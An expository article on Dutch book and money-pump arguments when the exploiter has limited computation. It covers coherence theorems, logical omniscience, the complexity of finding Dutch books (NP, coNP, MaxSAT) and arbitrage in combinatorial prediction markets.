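# Dutch books and money pumps run by computationally bounded exploiters

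## Dutch books, money pumps and the assumption of unlimited computation

A Dutch book is a set of bets, each acceptable at an agent's own prices, that together lose the agent money in every possible case. A money pump is a series of trades, each of which the agent prefers to make, that returns the agent to where it began with less money. Philosophers, statisticians and economists use both as tests of rational belief and choice. An agent is coherent if it is vulnerable to neither. An exploiter is anyone who profits from an agent's inconsistencies, and the classical tests set no limit on how much computation an exploiter can use. A weaker standard counts an agent as coherent if no exploiter with limited computation can profit from it.

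Mahtani's *Dutch Books, Coherence, and Logical Consistency* gives an example of a Dutch book. Alan has a confidence of 0.6 that all whales are mammals and 0.5 that not all whales are mammals. Suppose his confidence in a claim sets the price at which he will buy or sell a ticket that pays £1 if the claim is true and nothing otherwise. A bookie sells him the first ticket for 60p and the second for 50p. Exactly one ticket will pay out, so Alan has spent £1.10 to get £1 back and loses 10p whether or not all whales are mammals. If his prices had been 40p and 50p, the bookie would have bought both tickets from him for 90p and collected £1. Alan avoids a sure loss both as a buyer and as a seller only if his two prices add up to £1.

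An agent can lose a bet without being incoherent. Mahtani's second character, Betty, pays 50p for a £1 ticket on heads after someone has tossed a fair coin out of her sight. The coin shows tails and she loses, though nothing is wrong with her beliefs. To distinguish her case from Alan's, the usual account (which Mahtani sets out before amending it) gives the bookie a spreadsheet of the agent's claims and confidences and no other information about the world. The spreadsheet is enough to beat Alan but not Betty.

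### The Dutch book theorem

The Cambridge philosopher Frank Ramsey remarked in 1926 that anyone whose degrees of belief broke the laws of probability could lose to a "cunning bettor" (quoted in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Dutch Book Arguments*). The Italian statistician de Finetti developed the full theory in *La prévision* (1937).

De Finetti's theorem concerns a finite list of sentences, each with a price between 0 and 1. A world is an assignment of true or false to every sentence, and the theorem considers only worlds that respect logic, so no world makes a sentence and its negation both true. The prices avoid every Dutch book exactly when there is a probability distribution over those worlds such that the price of each sentence equals the total probability of the worlds where it is true.

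Suppose first that such weights exist. Each ticket's price then equals its average payout, so the average gain is zero on each bet and on any combination of bets, bought or sold. A gain that averages zero cannot be negative in every world, so there is no Dutch book. The mathematicians R. Sherman Lehman and John Kemeny independently proved versions of this half in 1955.

For the other half, the bookie needs a strategy that guarantees a profit against each set of prices that breaks the rules. Some of these strategies are short. If an agent sells tickets on a tautology (a sentence true in every row of its truth table) for 90p, the bookie buys one and collects £1. Now suppose that only one team can win, and the agent prices a win for the red team at 0.3, a win for the blue team at 0.4, and "red or blue wins" at 0.6. The bookie sells the first two tickets for 70p and buys the third for 60p. The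 payouts cancel in every case, so the bookie keeps 10p.

*Understanding as No-Arbitrage* (Dragonevskiy, 2026) gives a compact version of a geometric argument that covers all the cases together. The agent's prices are the coordinates of a point. Each world is also a point, with a 1 for every true sentence and a 0 for every false one. The coherent prices are the weighted averages of the worlds, and they form a solid with flat faces. If the agent's point lies outside the solid, a plane separates the two, and the tilt of that plane determines how many tickets of each kind the bookie should buy or sell. If the bookie buys x(φ) tickets on each sentence φ (negative for sales) at the agent's price q(φ), and w(φ) is the 1 or 0 that φ has in world w, then the bookie's profit in that world is the sum of x(φ) × (w(φ) − q(φ)) over all the sentences. The sum is positive in every world because every world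 lies on the opposite side of the plane from the agent's point.

The distance from an agent's prices to the solid also determines how much profit a bookie can guarantee. Dragonevskiy restates a known result about a bookie who may trade one ticket in total, split across sentences in any way. The largest profit the bookie can guarantee equals the largest gap on any one sentence between the agent's prices and the nearest coherent ones. Alan's nearest coherent prices are 0.55 and 0.45, which differ from his own by 0.05 on each claim. A bookie who sells him half a ticket on each claim makes 5p for certain.

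Some authors use a looser definition. *A Dutch Book theorem for partial subjective probability* (2014) defines a weak Dutch book as one on which the buyer never gains and loses in at least one world. Anyone who pays £1 for a ticket that pays out at most £1 and possibly nothing has bought a weak Dutch book, even if their prices form a probability distribution. De Finetti's theorem concerns strict Dutch books, on which the buyer loses in every world.

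The theorem is mathematics, but concluding from it that an agent is irrational requires further premises. The agent has to be willing to buy or sell bets at its price, and to accept together the bets it would accept singly. In an example from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, a person with four dollars who needs two for the bus might take either of two 2-dollar bets and sensibly refuse the pair. An agent can also decline to bet at all. The philosopher Alan Hájek has pointed out that incoherent prices expose an agent to sure gains as much as to sure losses, if a bookie takes the wrong side. A popular reply, which has support in Ramsey's text, is that the bets only illustrate an inconsistency in how the agent values things. On that reading, the existence of a losing combination of bets is already a fault, even if no bookie ever offers it.

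### A money pump

The parallel argument about preferences needs at least three options. In Gustafsson's *Money-Pump Arguments* (2022), a university dean has three contracts for a job candidate: a full professorship at 5,000 dollars (A), an associate professorship at 5,500 (B) and an assistant professorship at 6,000 (C). The candidate prefers A to B and B to C, because each step up in rank costs only a little pay, but prefers C to A, because the difference in pay over two steps is large. The candidate starts with A and pays the dean 20 dollars to exchange it for C, then 20 dollars to exchange C for B, and another 20 to exchange B for A. The candidate now holds A again but is 60 dollars poorer, and the dean can repeat the same trades.

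The pump works only if the candidate accepts every trade it prefers and judges each one as if it were the only trade it would ever make, which Gustafsson calls myopic choice. A candidate that knew the three offers in advance could reason backwards. It would pay to get A at the third offer, so accepting the second would leave it with A after spending 60 dollars in total, while refusing would leave it with C after spending 20. It prefers C, so it would stop after one trade, with a contract it likes better than the one it began with.

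Foresight does not generally protect agents with cyclic preferences from money pumps. *A Simpler More Compelling Money Pump with Foresight* (Gustafsson and Rabinowicz, 2020) describes a pump that works against agents who look ahead, and Gustafsson's book describes one that collects its fee at the start. In the pump from the book, the agent holds A and prefers A to B, B to C, and C to A. The exploiter first offers to let it keep A for good in return for a small fee. If the agent refuses, it may swap A for B, and if it refuses that too, it may swap A for C. The agent foresees that it would accept C at the last step, so it would take B at the second step because it prefers B to C. Its first choice is therefore between paying the fee to keep A and ending up with B. Since it prefers A to B by more than the fee, it pays to keep A.

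Gustafsson holds that in all such arguments the exploiter must not use knowledge that the agent lacks, because losing to someone better informed isn't necessarily a sign of irrationality. It is disputed whether a calculation that only the exploiter has finished counts as such knowledge.

### Where unlimited computation enters

The Dutch book argument assumes unlimited computation for both the bookie and the agent. The bookie can see at a glance which combination of bets guarantees that Alan loses. But when the prices cover several hundred interlocking sentences, the bookie has to find the right combination among endlessly many and be sure that it wins in every world, and a hundred independent claims already allow about 10³⁰ worlds. The theorem guarantees that the combination exists but puts no limit on the computation needed to find it. The philosophers Ralph Kennedy and Charles Chihara observed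 in 1979 that incoherent prices might go unexploited even when the agent has to bet, since making the book could require knowing some very complicated logical truth.

The agent has a harder task. It must price every logical truth at 1, however long or obscure, because a logical truth holds in every world and any lower price opens the agent to a sure loss. This assumes that the agent already knows every logical consequence of its beliefs, an idealisation philosophers call logical omniscience. Nobody comes close to it. Aaronson (2011) remarks in *Why Philosophers Should Care About Computational Complexity* that a person can know the rules of arithmetic without knowing Fermat's Last Theorem, and the rules of chess without knowing whether White can force a win.

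The statistician Leonard Savage illustrated the difficulty with pi, in a passage that the philosopher Ian Hacking took as his starting point. To comply with the theory, someone who has to risk money on a remote digit of pi must compute the digit, even if the computing costs more than the prize. An agent with no idea which digit is in decimal place 10¹⁰⁰ might assign each of the ten possibilities a probability of 0.1, and so price a ticket paying £1 on each at 10p. These probabilities sum to 1. But the definition of pi settles the digit, so if the worlds must respect arithmetic, one of the ten claims is true in all of them and the other nine are true in none. A bookie who knew the digit could sell the agent the nine worthless tickets for 90p, buy the winning one for 10p, and finish £1.80 ahead. The agent cannot avoid this by computing the digit, because every known method takes far more steps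 than any computer could perform.

Arithmetic with much smaller numbers raises the same problem. Aaronson borrows an example from the philosopher Robert Stalnaker. Many people can quickly confirm that 43 × 37 = 1591, since (40 + 3)(40 − 3) is 1600 − 9, but the same people get stuck when asked for the prime factors of 1591, even though the two answers carry the same information. If prices depend on the information and not on the wording, the theory cannot account for this difference.

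Requiring an agent to avoid every Dutch book can favor guessing over following the evidence. Suppose an agent knows that a sentence is either a logical truth or a logical falsehood but cannot tell which. A price of 0.5 seems to reflect its evidence fairly, but it guarantees exposure to a Dutch book, while a blind guess of 0 or 1 might be right and avoid one. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy uses cases like this to question whether rational confidence and safe betting odds are the same thing.

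How much the theory demands depends on which truths must have the price 1. If all logical truths must, no mechanical procedure can distinguish them from other sentences, even with unlimited time. Truth tables can identify the tautologies of propositional logic, which deals only with connectives such as "and", "or" and "not", but writing them out can take too long.

### Polynomial time, NP and coNP

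Complexity theory, a branch of computer science, measures such obstacles. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Computational Complexity Theory* explains that the usual test of feasibility is polynomial time, meaning that the number of steps grows no faster than some fixed power of the size of the input. Multiplication passes this test, since the method taught in schools takes about n² steps for two n-digit numbers, or roughly a million steps for thousand-digit numbers. Writing out a truth table fails it, because a table with n basic sentences has 2ⁿ rows, which for a thousand sentences is a number 302 digits long.

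Calling polynomial growth efficient and exponential growth inefficient is a convention, but a robust one. Almost any change in the design of an ordinary computer leaves the classification the same, and an efficient method that calls on another efficient method is still efficient. Aaronson concedes that a method needing n¹⁰⁰⁰⁰ steps would count as efficient and be useless. The convention also concerns only growth, so it doesn't show whether a single problem of fixed size is feasible. Perfect play on an ordinary chessboard might take 10⁶⁰ steps, which is infeasible in practice but trivially polynomial because the number is constant.

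NP is the class of yes-or-no questions for which a yes answer has a short proof that a computer can check in polynomial time. One example is satisfiability, the question of whether some assignment of true and false to the basic sentences of a propositional formula makes the formula true. A computer can check a given assignment quickly, but finding one that works may mean searching through 2ⁿ candidates, where n is the number of basic sentences. Stephen Cook and Leonid Levin independently proved in the early 1970s that satisfiability is NP-complete, which means that a polynomial-time method for it would yield one for every problem in NP.

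For a problem in coNP, a "no" answer can be checked quickly. The standard example is deciding whether a formula is a tautology. One false row of the truth table shows that it is not, but confirming that it is seems to require, in the worst case, something like checking every row. This problem is complete for coNP in the same sense, and an agent faces it if it wants to assign price 1 to exactly the sentences that propositional logic guarantees. An agent can avoid the problem by picking one row of the table and pricing every sentence as if that row were the truth. It then computes its prices quickly and avoids every Dutch book on these sentences, but it is certain about everything.

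Nobody has proved that NP-complete problems lack polynomial-time methods (the question known as P versus NP), or that NP and coNP differ. Nearly all complexity theorists believe both, and "hard on the usual assumptions" means hard if beliefs of this sort are correct. Searching for Dutch books is hard in this sense because deciding whether a list of prices is coherent is NP-complete, so the bookie faces much the same difficulty as the agent.

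### Limiting the exploiter

If neither the agent nor the exploiter can do the unlimited computation that the classical argument assumes, we can either give up exploitability as a test of belief or keep the test and limit the exploiter. With a limited exploiter, an agent passes if no exploiter within a stated bound on time, memory or size of book can be sure of a profit. Failing to foresee what nobody within that bound could work out then no longer counts against the agent.

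Dragonevskiy, who wants to measure how well language models understand what they assert, precisely defines one such test. The exploiter may use at most k sentences in a book, linked by a known rule of inference, and the agent passes at level (k, ε) if no such book guarantees a profit above ε per ticket traded. Alan fails at k = 2 for any ε below 0.05. Dragonevskiy cites the theory of logical induction, in which the exploiters are traders that run in polynomial time, as a forerunner. An agent that passes may still lose all its money to an exploiter outside the bound.

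Bounds on time need more care than bounds on the size of a book. Against the agent who prices "the digit in place 10¹⁰⁰ is 7" at 0.1, either a tiny program that buys the ticket or a tiny program that sells it wins immediately. Nobody knows which, but no time limit excludes the winner. Aaronson's suggestion for dealing with logical omniscience, to consider infinite families of questions instead of single ones, also applies here. If the nth bet concerns the digit in place 10ⁿ and the bets never end, a program of finite length cannot store all the answers in advance. It has to compute them as the bets are made, and no known method does this in time polynomial in n.

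## Whether losing to a better calculator shows incoherence

Limiting the exploiter's computation is reasonable only if an agent can lose to a better calculator without being at fault. Philosophers disagree about whether this is possible, and the answer depends largely on a usually unstated premise of the Dutch book argument.

### The premise of equal knowledge

In the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's account, the Dutch book argument concludes that an agent ought to obey the laws of probability because its degrees of belief would otherwise expose it to a sure loss. That conclusion follows only if the bettor can guarantee the loss without knowing anything the agent doesn't.

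Without that premise nobody would pass the test. Mahtani imagines a bookie who offers Betty a ticket on heads only when the coin has landed tails. Betty would lose every bet, but only because the bookie had seen the coin. In another of her examples, an agent's confidence that a cricket match will be cancelled rises from 1/2 in the morning to 3/4 by lunchtime. A bookie who knew this in advance could buy a ticket on cancellation from the agent for 50p in the morning and sell it back for 75p at lunchtime, even though changing one's mind isn't wrong.

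The premise is harder to apply to calculations. Suppose an agent has measured the two shorter sides of a right-angled triangle as 119 and 120 metres, and pays 50p for a ticket worth £1 if the third side is longer than 170 metres. The bookie has worked out that the third side is 169 metres (119² + 120² = 169²) and is certain to win. The agent had the same measurements as the bookie but had not done the sum, and it may have been as ignorant of the result as Betty was of the coin.

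Three further bets bring out the differences between the main views:

- The contradiction: an agent prices "p and not-p" at 0.1. A bookie sells it the ticket and keeps the 10p.
- The factoring bet: an agent sees a 300-digit number and learns that it is the product of two large primes. Large primes end in 1, 3, 7 or 9, so the agent prices each possible last digit of the smaller prime at 0.25. The bookie chose the primes and multiplied them, which is vastly easier than recovering them from the product. By selling the three losing tickets and buying the winning one, the bookie makes £1.50.
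- The pi bet: an agent prices each possible value of some digit of pi at 0.1. Anyone could compute the digit in an hour, and the bookie has done so.

### Counting every loss that logic guarantees

On the strict view, an agent is incoherent whenever logic and arithmetic guarantee that it loses at its own prices, so the agents in all three bets are incoherent. The argument for this view is that the loss follows from the agent's own beliefs and the way it values bets, so the defect is in the agent. The bookie needs skill in logic and mathematics, as Eells explains in *Bayesian Problems of Old Evidence*, but no extra knowledge of the facts.

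The usual objection is that nobody can meet this standard. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy adds that for most people even trying to remove every such inconsistency would be counterproductive. An agent can avoid losing the factoring bet by having no opinion about the last digit, but that hardly makes it more rational than one that uses what it knows about primes. Defenders of the strict view can reply that it describes an ideal.

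Even as an ideal, strict coherence has trouble with mathematical discovery. Eells discusses the philosopher Clark Glymour's example of an anomaly in Mercury's orbit, which astronomers knew about long before Einstein published his equations for gravity. The anomaly still supported the equations, and one explanation is that physicists learned that the equations implied it. A strictly coherent agent would have been certain of that implication all along, so discovering it could not have made the agent more confident in the equations. Eells also mentions blackjack players, who have used computer simulations to compare strategies because the mathematics was too hard. It seems reasonable for them to be unsure of the answer beforehand and to learn from the simulations.

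### Counting only what the agent could have excluded

In 1967 Hacking proposed replacing logical possibility with what he called personal possibility. A sentence is possible for an agent if the agent does not know that it is false. Only sentences the agent knows to be true must have the price 1. In Hacking's sense of knowledge, someone may know p, know that p implies q, and know the rule for combining them, yet not know q because they have never put them together. The bookie may know no more than the agent in this sense.

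The agents in the factoring bet, the pi bet and the triangle example all pass by this standard. The agent that prices a contradiction at 0.1 fails only if it has noticed that the sentence is false. Eells objects that Hacking therefore requires only that agents not know they are incoherent. The standard depends on what each agent doesn't know, so an agent that never calculates anything can easily meet it.

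One reply is to treat a failure to calculate as a separate fault. The statistician I. J. Good showed in 1967 that free information never lowers the value an agent expects from its choices, and a similar argument can apply to calculations. If naming the digit of pi wins £100, a guess is worth £10 and an answer computed in an hour is worth £100, so the agent should compute unless the hour costs more than £90. An hour's work would not help with the factoring bet. This reply therefore distinguishes the two bets, which Hacking's test alone does not do. But the fault it identifies is in how the agent spends its time, not in the agent's prices.

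The philosopher Daniel Garber tried in 1983 to set a standard that didn't depend on what the agent had noticed. His agents must recognize every tautology in a simple language of "and", "or" and "not", but may treat all other logical structure as opaque. Eells finds this too demanding, because the agent must be certain of a tautology thousands of pages long, and also too lenient, because the agent may doubt that everything that is F is F. A richer language would raise the same problem elsewhere, so Eells suggests sorting logical facts by their complexity, or treating rationality as a matter of degree. He leaves the measure of complexity to others.

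In 2004 the logician Haim Gaifman proposed limiting an agent's reasoning to a finite collection of sentences. A logical relation constrains the agent's prices only if it can be proved entirely within that collection. A contradiction has a very short refutation, so an agent that prices one at 0.1 is incoherent by this standard. In the factoring bet, the short proof of the last digit uses a sentence stating that two particular primes multiply to the 300-digit number. The agent doesn't know which primes to write down, so its collection lacks that sentence and it counts as coherent. If the bookie shows it the primes, it can multiply them and must then change its prices. In the pi bet, the agent's coherence depends on whether its collection includes the steps of an hour's computation.

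Gaifman's account comes closest to the intuitive verdicts, but only with a suitable collection of sentences, and logic doesn't determine which collection is suitable. Leaving one line of a proof out of the collection can excuse an agent from accepting an easy conclusion, and adding a sentence can make coherent prices incoherent. Gaifman accepted that subjective probabilities shift with context in this way, but anyone testing an agent still has to choose the context.

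### Hiding the meanings of words

Mahtani instead lets the bookie know any fact about the world, but hides the meanings of all the non-logical words in the agent's claims. On this account, an agent is incoherent if some set of bets it accepts as fair would lose money under every interpretation of those words. Alan is still incoherent, because his two claims contradict each other whatever "whales" means.

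Mahtani introduced this test so that agents would not count as incoherent just because they are unsure of their own states of mind. Charlotte has a confidence of 0.75 that London is a capital city, but is only 80 per cent sure that her confidence is 0.75. A bookie who can see her confidence levels pays her 80p for a ticket that returns £1 if her confidence is 0.75, and is certain to make 20p. Mahtani regards Charlotte as coherent. If the bookie doesn't know what "confidence" means, the profit is no longer certain.

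The same restriction protects the agents in the factoring bet and the pi bet, since "prime", "pi" and the numerals are non-logical words. The agent that prices a contradiction at 0.1 fails Mahtani's test, because "and" and "not" keep their meanings. The test does not require agents to do arithmetic, but it does require them to recognize every sentence that is true by its form, however long.

The test also misses some plain mistakes, as Pust (2021) argues in *Dutch Books and Logical Form*. Suppose an agent prices "Ann is taller than Bob and Bob is taller than Cal" at 40p and "Ann is taller than Cal" at 20p. A bookie who sells the agent the first ticket and buys the second makes at least 20p. The profit depends on what "taller" means, so the agent passes Mahtani's test. Pust thinks a Dutch book should reveal any irrationality one can detect without further evidence about the outside world.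 That standard covers the mistake about heights, but it also seems to cover the factoring bet, since finding the primes takes only calculation.

Mahtani later became more sceptical about the whole approach. In *Dutch Book and Accuracy Theorems* (2020), she shows that a "guaranteed" loss can mean several things. George Orwell was Eric Blair, and on standard accounts of names there is no possible world in which they are different people. Someone who has never heard of Blair and bets that Orwell was not Blair therefore loses in every possible world, but not in every world that is possible as far as they know. Mahtani finds no satisfactory way to choose one reading or combine them all, and concludes that Dutch book theorems cannot justify any principle of rationality. Her argument matters less to someone who only wants to know which exploiters can profit from an agent, because they can choose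 a reading and say why it suits their purpose.

### Learning from losses

Abram Demski, a researcher on the theory of rational agents, sees no principled distinction between not knowing a fact and not knowing the result of a calculation. On his view, an agent learns to avoid logical mistakes in the same way it learns that the sun rises every morning. It cannot guarantee that it will never accept a Dutch book, but it can limit how much it loses before it corrects its prices.

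Such a limit can arise in a simple model. Suppose an agent bets on a new digit of pi every day, using tickets that pay £1 if the digit they name is correct, and sets its prices by taking a weighted average of several forecasting methods. One method runs the hour-long program and is always right, but starts with only a hundredth of the total weight. After each digit appears, the agent multiplies each method's weight by the probability that method gave to the digit, then rescales the weights to add up to 1. The product of the agent's prices for the correct digits never falls below 1/100, so a bookie who buys one winning ticket a day can make at most ln 100 pounds, or about £4.61, however long the betting lasts.

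This works for pi because the agent has the resources to run the program. In a series of factoring bets it has no comparable method, but it could include the rule "the bookie is right", which would soon gain weight if the bookie kept winning. Demski accepts that an agent may stop dealing with a bookie for this reason. The agent would then be changing its price after seeing which side the bookie wants, whereas the classical argument requires it to set a price first and trade either way at that price.

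The main objection is that a limit on total losses allows any finite series of blunders. An agent that loses money betting on a contradiction today still meets the standard if it eventually stops. The limit may also exceed everything the agent owns. With £1,000 tickets, the £4.61 in the example becomes about £4,600. Demski can answer that a sensible agent starts out nearly certain of elementary logic and so loses little on contradictions, but the guarantee doesn't require this.

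### What a definition of bounded exploitability must fix

A definition of incoherence must first state the exploiter's resources, because an exploiter can win the pi bet with a day to compute but not with a minute. *Plausibility and probability in deductive reasoning* (MacFie, 2017) discusses models of arbitrage (riskless profit from inconsistent prices) by traders with limited computational resources.

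Limiting the exploiter's computation is not enough if the exploiter can have private information. The bookie in the factoring bet did only one multiplication, so almost any time limit would allow that strategy. To exclude the bookie, the definition has to require that both sides start with the same information. If it allows a secret like the bookie's, known as a trapdoor, an agent may be safe from everyone except the person who set the problem.

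The definition must also specify the worlds in which the bookie has to profit. If these are only the worlds where arithmetic holds, the bookie in the factoring bet makes £1.50 in all of them. If they also include worlds that nobody has yet ruled out by proof, the bookie bought the wrong ticket in some of them and loses 50p, so the bets are no longer a Dutch book.

Unsettled bets are a further complication. Suppose A and B exclude each other, and the agent prices "A or B" at more than the sum of its prices for A and B. In the standard Dutch book, the bookie sells the agent a ticket on "A or B" and buys tickets on A and on B from the agent. But mathematicians can sometimes prove "A or B" without proving either part, and the bookie would then have to pay out £1 while the tickets on A and B remained unsettled. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes a Dutch book argument by the philosopher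 Brian Weatherson for different laws of probability. These laws are based on intuitionistic logic, in which "A or not-A" is not automatically true.

Another choice is how much risk the exploiter may run. A bookie with a Dutch book risks nothing, but a trader who bets every day may have to lose a few pounds before making a profit. Without a limit on debt, the test would be too easy for exploiters to pass. A gambler who bets £1 on a fair coin and doubles the stake after each loss until they win will almost surely finish £1 ahead, but there is no limit to how much they may owe first.

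Finally, the definition must say whether one loss is enough or only endless losses count. If one loss is enough, a program that happens to contain the right digit of pi still wins. Requiring endless losses rules out such lucky wins, but it also lets the agent make any finite number of mistakes. *Logical Induction* (Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues, 2016) takes the second approach. Under its definition, a polynomial-time trader exploits the market only if the trader's possible gains grow without limit while its possible losses stay bounded, counting only the worlds that proofs have not yet excluded.

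## How hard it is to find a Dutch book or a money pump

Limiting an exploiter's computation protects an agent only if exploiting the agent takes a lot of computation. Often it takes very little, as with Alan, who priced a claim at 60p and its negation at 50p. But when an agent has priced many logically related claims, finding a Dutch book, or even confirming that a given set of bets is one, may take more steps than any computer could perform. Finding a money pump can be just as hard, though confirming one is easy.

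### The largest guaranteed profit

An exploiter with a sure profit can increase it without limit by scaling up all the stakes, so *From Prompts to Posteriors* (2026), which tests language models for Dutch books, treats a Dutch book as either present or absent. To measure how incoherent an agent is, we have to cap the exploiter's total stake. An agent's exploitability is the largest profit an exploiter can guarantee while trading at most one ticket in total.

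Calculating this number is a linear program, a problem of maximizing a quantity subject to constraints that only add up multiples of the variables. The exploiter chooses how many tickets x(φ) to buy on each sentence φ (negative for sales) and makes the number t as large as possible under two conditions:

- In every world w, the profit is at least t. This profit is again the sum of x(φ) × (w(φ) − q(φ)), with q(φ) the agent's price and w(φ) the 1 or 0 that φ has in w.
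- The sizes of the x(φ), ignoring their signs, add up to at most 1.

The largest possible t is the exploitability. Computers can solve a linear program in time polynomial in the program's size, but this one has a constraint for every world, and n independent basic sentences allow 2ⁿ worlds.

The exploitability equals the distance from the agent's prices q to the nearest coherent prices, measured by the largest gap on any one sentence. To see why the exploiter can't guarantee more than this, note that any coherent list of prices μ is a weighted average of worlds. Averaged over those worlds with the same weights, the exploiter's profit is the sum of x(φ) × (μ(φ) − q(φ)). The exploiter trades at most one ticket, so this average is no larger than the largest gap between μ and q, and the profit in the worst world is no larger than the average.

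Dragonevskiy uses a minimax theorem to prove that the exploiter can also guarantee this much. In the proof, an opponent picks the world, possibly at random. If the opponent had to announce the odds first, those odds would give a coherent list of prices, and the exploiter would put the whole ticket on the sentence where that list differs most from the agent's prices. The opponent would do best to announce the coherent prices nearest to the agent's, and the exploiter's average profit would then equal the distance between the two lists. The theorem implies that the exploiter can guarantee the same profit even if it chooses a book first and the opponent responds.

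### An example with three genes

*Quantitative Logic Reasoning* (Finger, 2019) describes a doctor who believes that every patient with a certain disease has at least two of three genes. Studies show that each gene occurs in 60 per cent of patients. Suppose the doctor prices three tickets at 60p each, one for each gene, and each ticket pays £1 if a particular patient has that gene.

If the hypothesis about the genes is certain, only worlds with two or three genes are possible. An exploiter who buys a third of a ticket on each gene pays 60p and collects at least 66.7p, for a sure profit of 6.7p. No other book of this size guarantees more, because the doctor's prices each differ by only 6.7p from a coherent price of 66.7p per gene. Those prices are coherent because they are the average payouts across the three worlds with exactly two genes. The exploitability is therefore exactly 1/15 of a pound.

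In Finger's own version, the doctor also bets on the hypothesis. The doctor prices "the patient has gene 1 or gene 2" at £1, and does the same for the other two pairs. All eight combinations of genes count as worlds. The exploiter buys a ticket on each gene and sells the doctor a ticket on each pair, making 20p if the patient has one or two of the genes and £1.20 if the patient has none or all three. A guaranteed 20p from six tickets is 3.3p per ticket, half as much as before, because the exploiter now has to profit even if the hypothesis is false. Moving each price by 3.3p, up to 63.3p for each gene and down to 96.7p for each pair, makes the prices coherent, so again no book can guarantee more per ticket.

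### Checking prices and checking books

In computer science, the problem of deciding whether a list of prices is coherent is called probabilistic satisfiability. George Boole posed a version of it in 1854. As Finger explains, the problem is in NP because coherence always has a short proof. If prices for k sentences are coherent, they are a weighted average of the sentences' truth values in at most k + 1 worlds, however many worlds there are. Given those worlds and weights, anyone can check the arithmetic in polynomial time.

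The problem is also at least as hard as ordinary satisfiability, because if an agent prices every sentence on its list at £1, the prices are coherent exactly when some world makes all the sentences true. Georgakopoulos, Kavvadias and Papadimitriou proved in 1988 that the problem is NP-complete, even for some kinds of sentence whose ordinary satisfiability is easy to decide. It may be harder still if an agent's commitments can involve products of probabilities, as a claim that two events are independent does. According to *Probabilistic and Causal Satisfiability* (2025), that version is complete for ∃R, a class that contains problems such as deciding whether a system of polynomial equations has a real solution.

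The exploiter has to prove that the agent is incoherent. A book is short to write down, with at most one stake per sentence, but it is a Dutch book only if it wins in every world. One world where it fails to win is enough to refute it, while confirming it may mean checking 2ⁿ cases. A coherent agent can therefore prove its coherence by producing a few worlds, but an exploiter with a winning book may have no short proof that the book always wins, unless NP = coNP.

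Even books made of very simple tickets have this problem. Suppose an agent sells tickets on n conjunctions, each paying £1 if its conjunction is true, for £1/(n + 1) apiece, and an exploiter buys one of each. The tickets cost £n/(n + 1) in total, slightly less than £1, so the exploiter profits if at least one conjunction is true and loses the whole stake otherwise. The book therefore guarantees a profit exactly when at least one of the conjunctions is true in every possible case.

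With four conjunctions, each ticket costs 20 pence. Suppose the conjunctions are "p and q", "p and not q", "not p and r" and "not p and not r". Exactly one of them is true in every world, so the exploiter pays 80 pence for all four tickets and always collects £1. If the last conjunction is instead "not p and not r and s", the exploiter loses 80 pence when p, r and s are all false.

Finding such a gap among many conjunctions is as hard as satisfiability. In any formula that joins clauses with "and", each clause fails exactly when a matching conjunction is true. For example, "p or not q or r" fails exactly when "not p and q and not r" is true. These conjunctions cover every case exactly when no world satisfies the formula. A fast method for recognizing winning books would therefore solve satisfiability, so the task is coNP-hard.

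An exploiter may thus hold a winning book without being able to tell. With a thousand conjunctions, the book makes at least 0.1p if they cover every case and can lose 99.9p if they do not. Testing a million random worlds without finding a loss would show only that losing worlds are probably a small share of the total, and the actual world might still be one of them. Without certainty, the exploiter must either risk a loss or pass up some books that would have won.

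These results concern the worst case. An exploiter whose books have a fixed maximum size can search them all in polynomial time. There are also good methods for larger books, and Finger describes one that avoids listing every world. In betting terms, a program starts with a few worlds and finds a book that wins in all of them. A satisfiability solver then searches for a world where that book fails to win. If the solver finds one, the program adds it to the list and tries again. If there is no such world, the book is a Dutch book. If no book wins in all the listed worlds, the agent's prices are coherent. Each round may take exponential time, but modern solvers are fast on many large formulas.

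### The link with MaxSAT

The exploiter's check is also a form of MaxSAT, the problem of finding how many formulas in a list can be true together. Doty (2026) proves this in *Arbitrage Opportunities Correspond to Probability Inequality Identities*, using the proof assistant Isabelle, which checks every step by computer.

In Doty's example, traders will sell a ticket on "the NASDAQ will rise 1 per cent by Friday" for 40 cents and a similar ticket on the S&P 500 for 50 cents. Other traders will pay 30 cents for a ticket on both events and 70 cents for a ticket on at least one. An exploiter buys the first two tickets for 90 cents and sells the other two for a dollar. The payouts cancel whatever happens, so the exploiter keeps 10 cents.

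To turn this into MaxSAT, we can start with the $2.10 the exploiter would make if both purchased tickets paid out and neither of the sold ones did. The exploiter loses a dollar of this for each purchased ticket that fails and each sold ticket that pays. If A and B are the two events, it therefore loses a dollar for each true statement among "not A", "not B", "A and B" and "A or B". At most two of these can be true together, so the lowest possible profit is $2.10 − $2 = $0.10.

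For any book of whole tickets, the guaranteed profit is likewise the best imaginable profit minus the MaxSAT value. For the book of n conjunctions, the list is the clauses of the original formula, and the book always wins exactly when no world makes all n clauses true. Doty suggests that traders could use MaxSAT software to check a strategy for mistakes or look for profitable combinations of orders.

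### Markets with too many outcomes to list

These problems arise in practice in combinatorial prediction markets, where people bet on logically related events. Such a market often has an automated market maker, a program that always quotes a price. If its quotes are incoherent, traders can make a riskless profit from it.

Chen, Fortnow and colleagues (2008) studied a popular pricing rule by the economist Robin Hanson in *Complexity of Combinatorial Market Makers*. The rule gives each outcome the weight e^(q/b), where q is the number of tickets sold on that outcome and b is a constant. The price of an event is its share of the total weight. These prices are always coherent, and with N outcomes and no tickets sold at the start, the market maker can lose at most b × ln N. But a race with n horses has n! finishing orders, and computing the exact prices is #P-hard even if people can bet only on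 a particular horse finishing in a particular position. Solving a #P problem means counting its solutions, which is at least as hard as deciding whether one exists. Chen and colleagues prove the result by choosing the numbers of tickets sold so that anyone who knew the prices could work out how many finishing orders satisfy a set of restrictions.

It is nevertheless easy to check whether prices for these bets are coherent. By a theorem of Garrett Birkhoff, they are coherent exactly when the prices for each horse add up to £1 and the prices for each position do too. It is hard for the market maker to compute the particular coherent prices that Hanson's rule requires, but an exploiter would not need those prices to take advantage of a careless market maker.

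Other bets are hard for both sides. Chen and colleagues report earlier results about an auctioneer who, like an exploiter, combines traders' offers without taking any risk. When traders can bet on any combination of events joined by "and", "or" and "not", deciding whether a riskless combination of offers exists is coNP-complete if the auctioneer can accept part of an offer. It appears to be harder still if the auctioneer must accept offers whole, because there are many combinations to try and each is hard to check.

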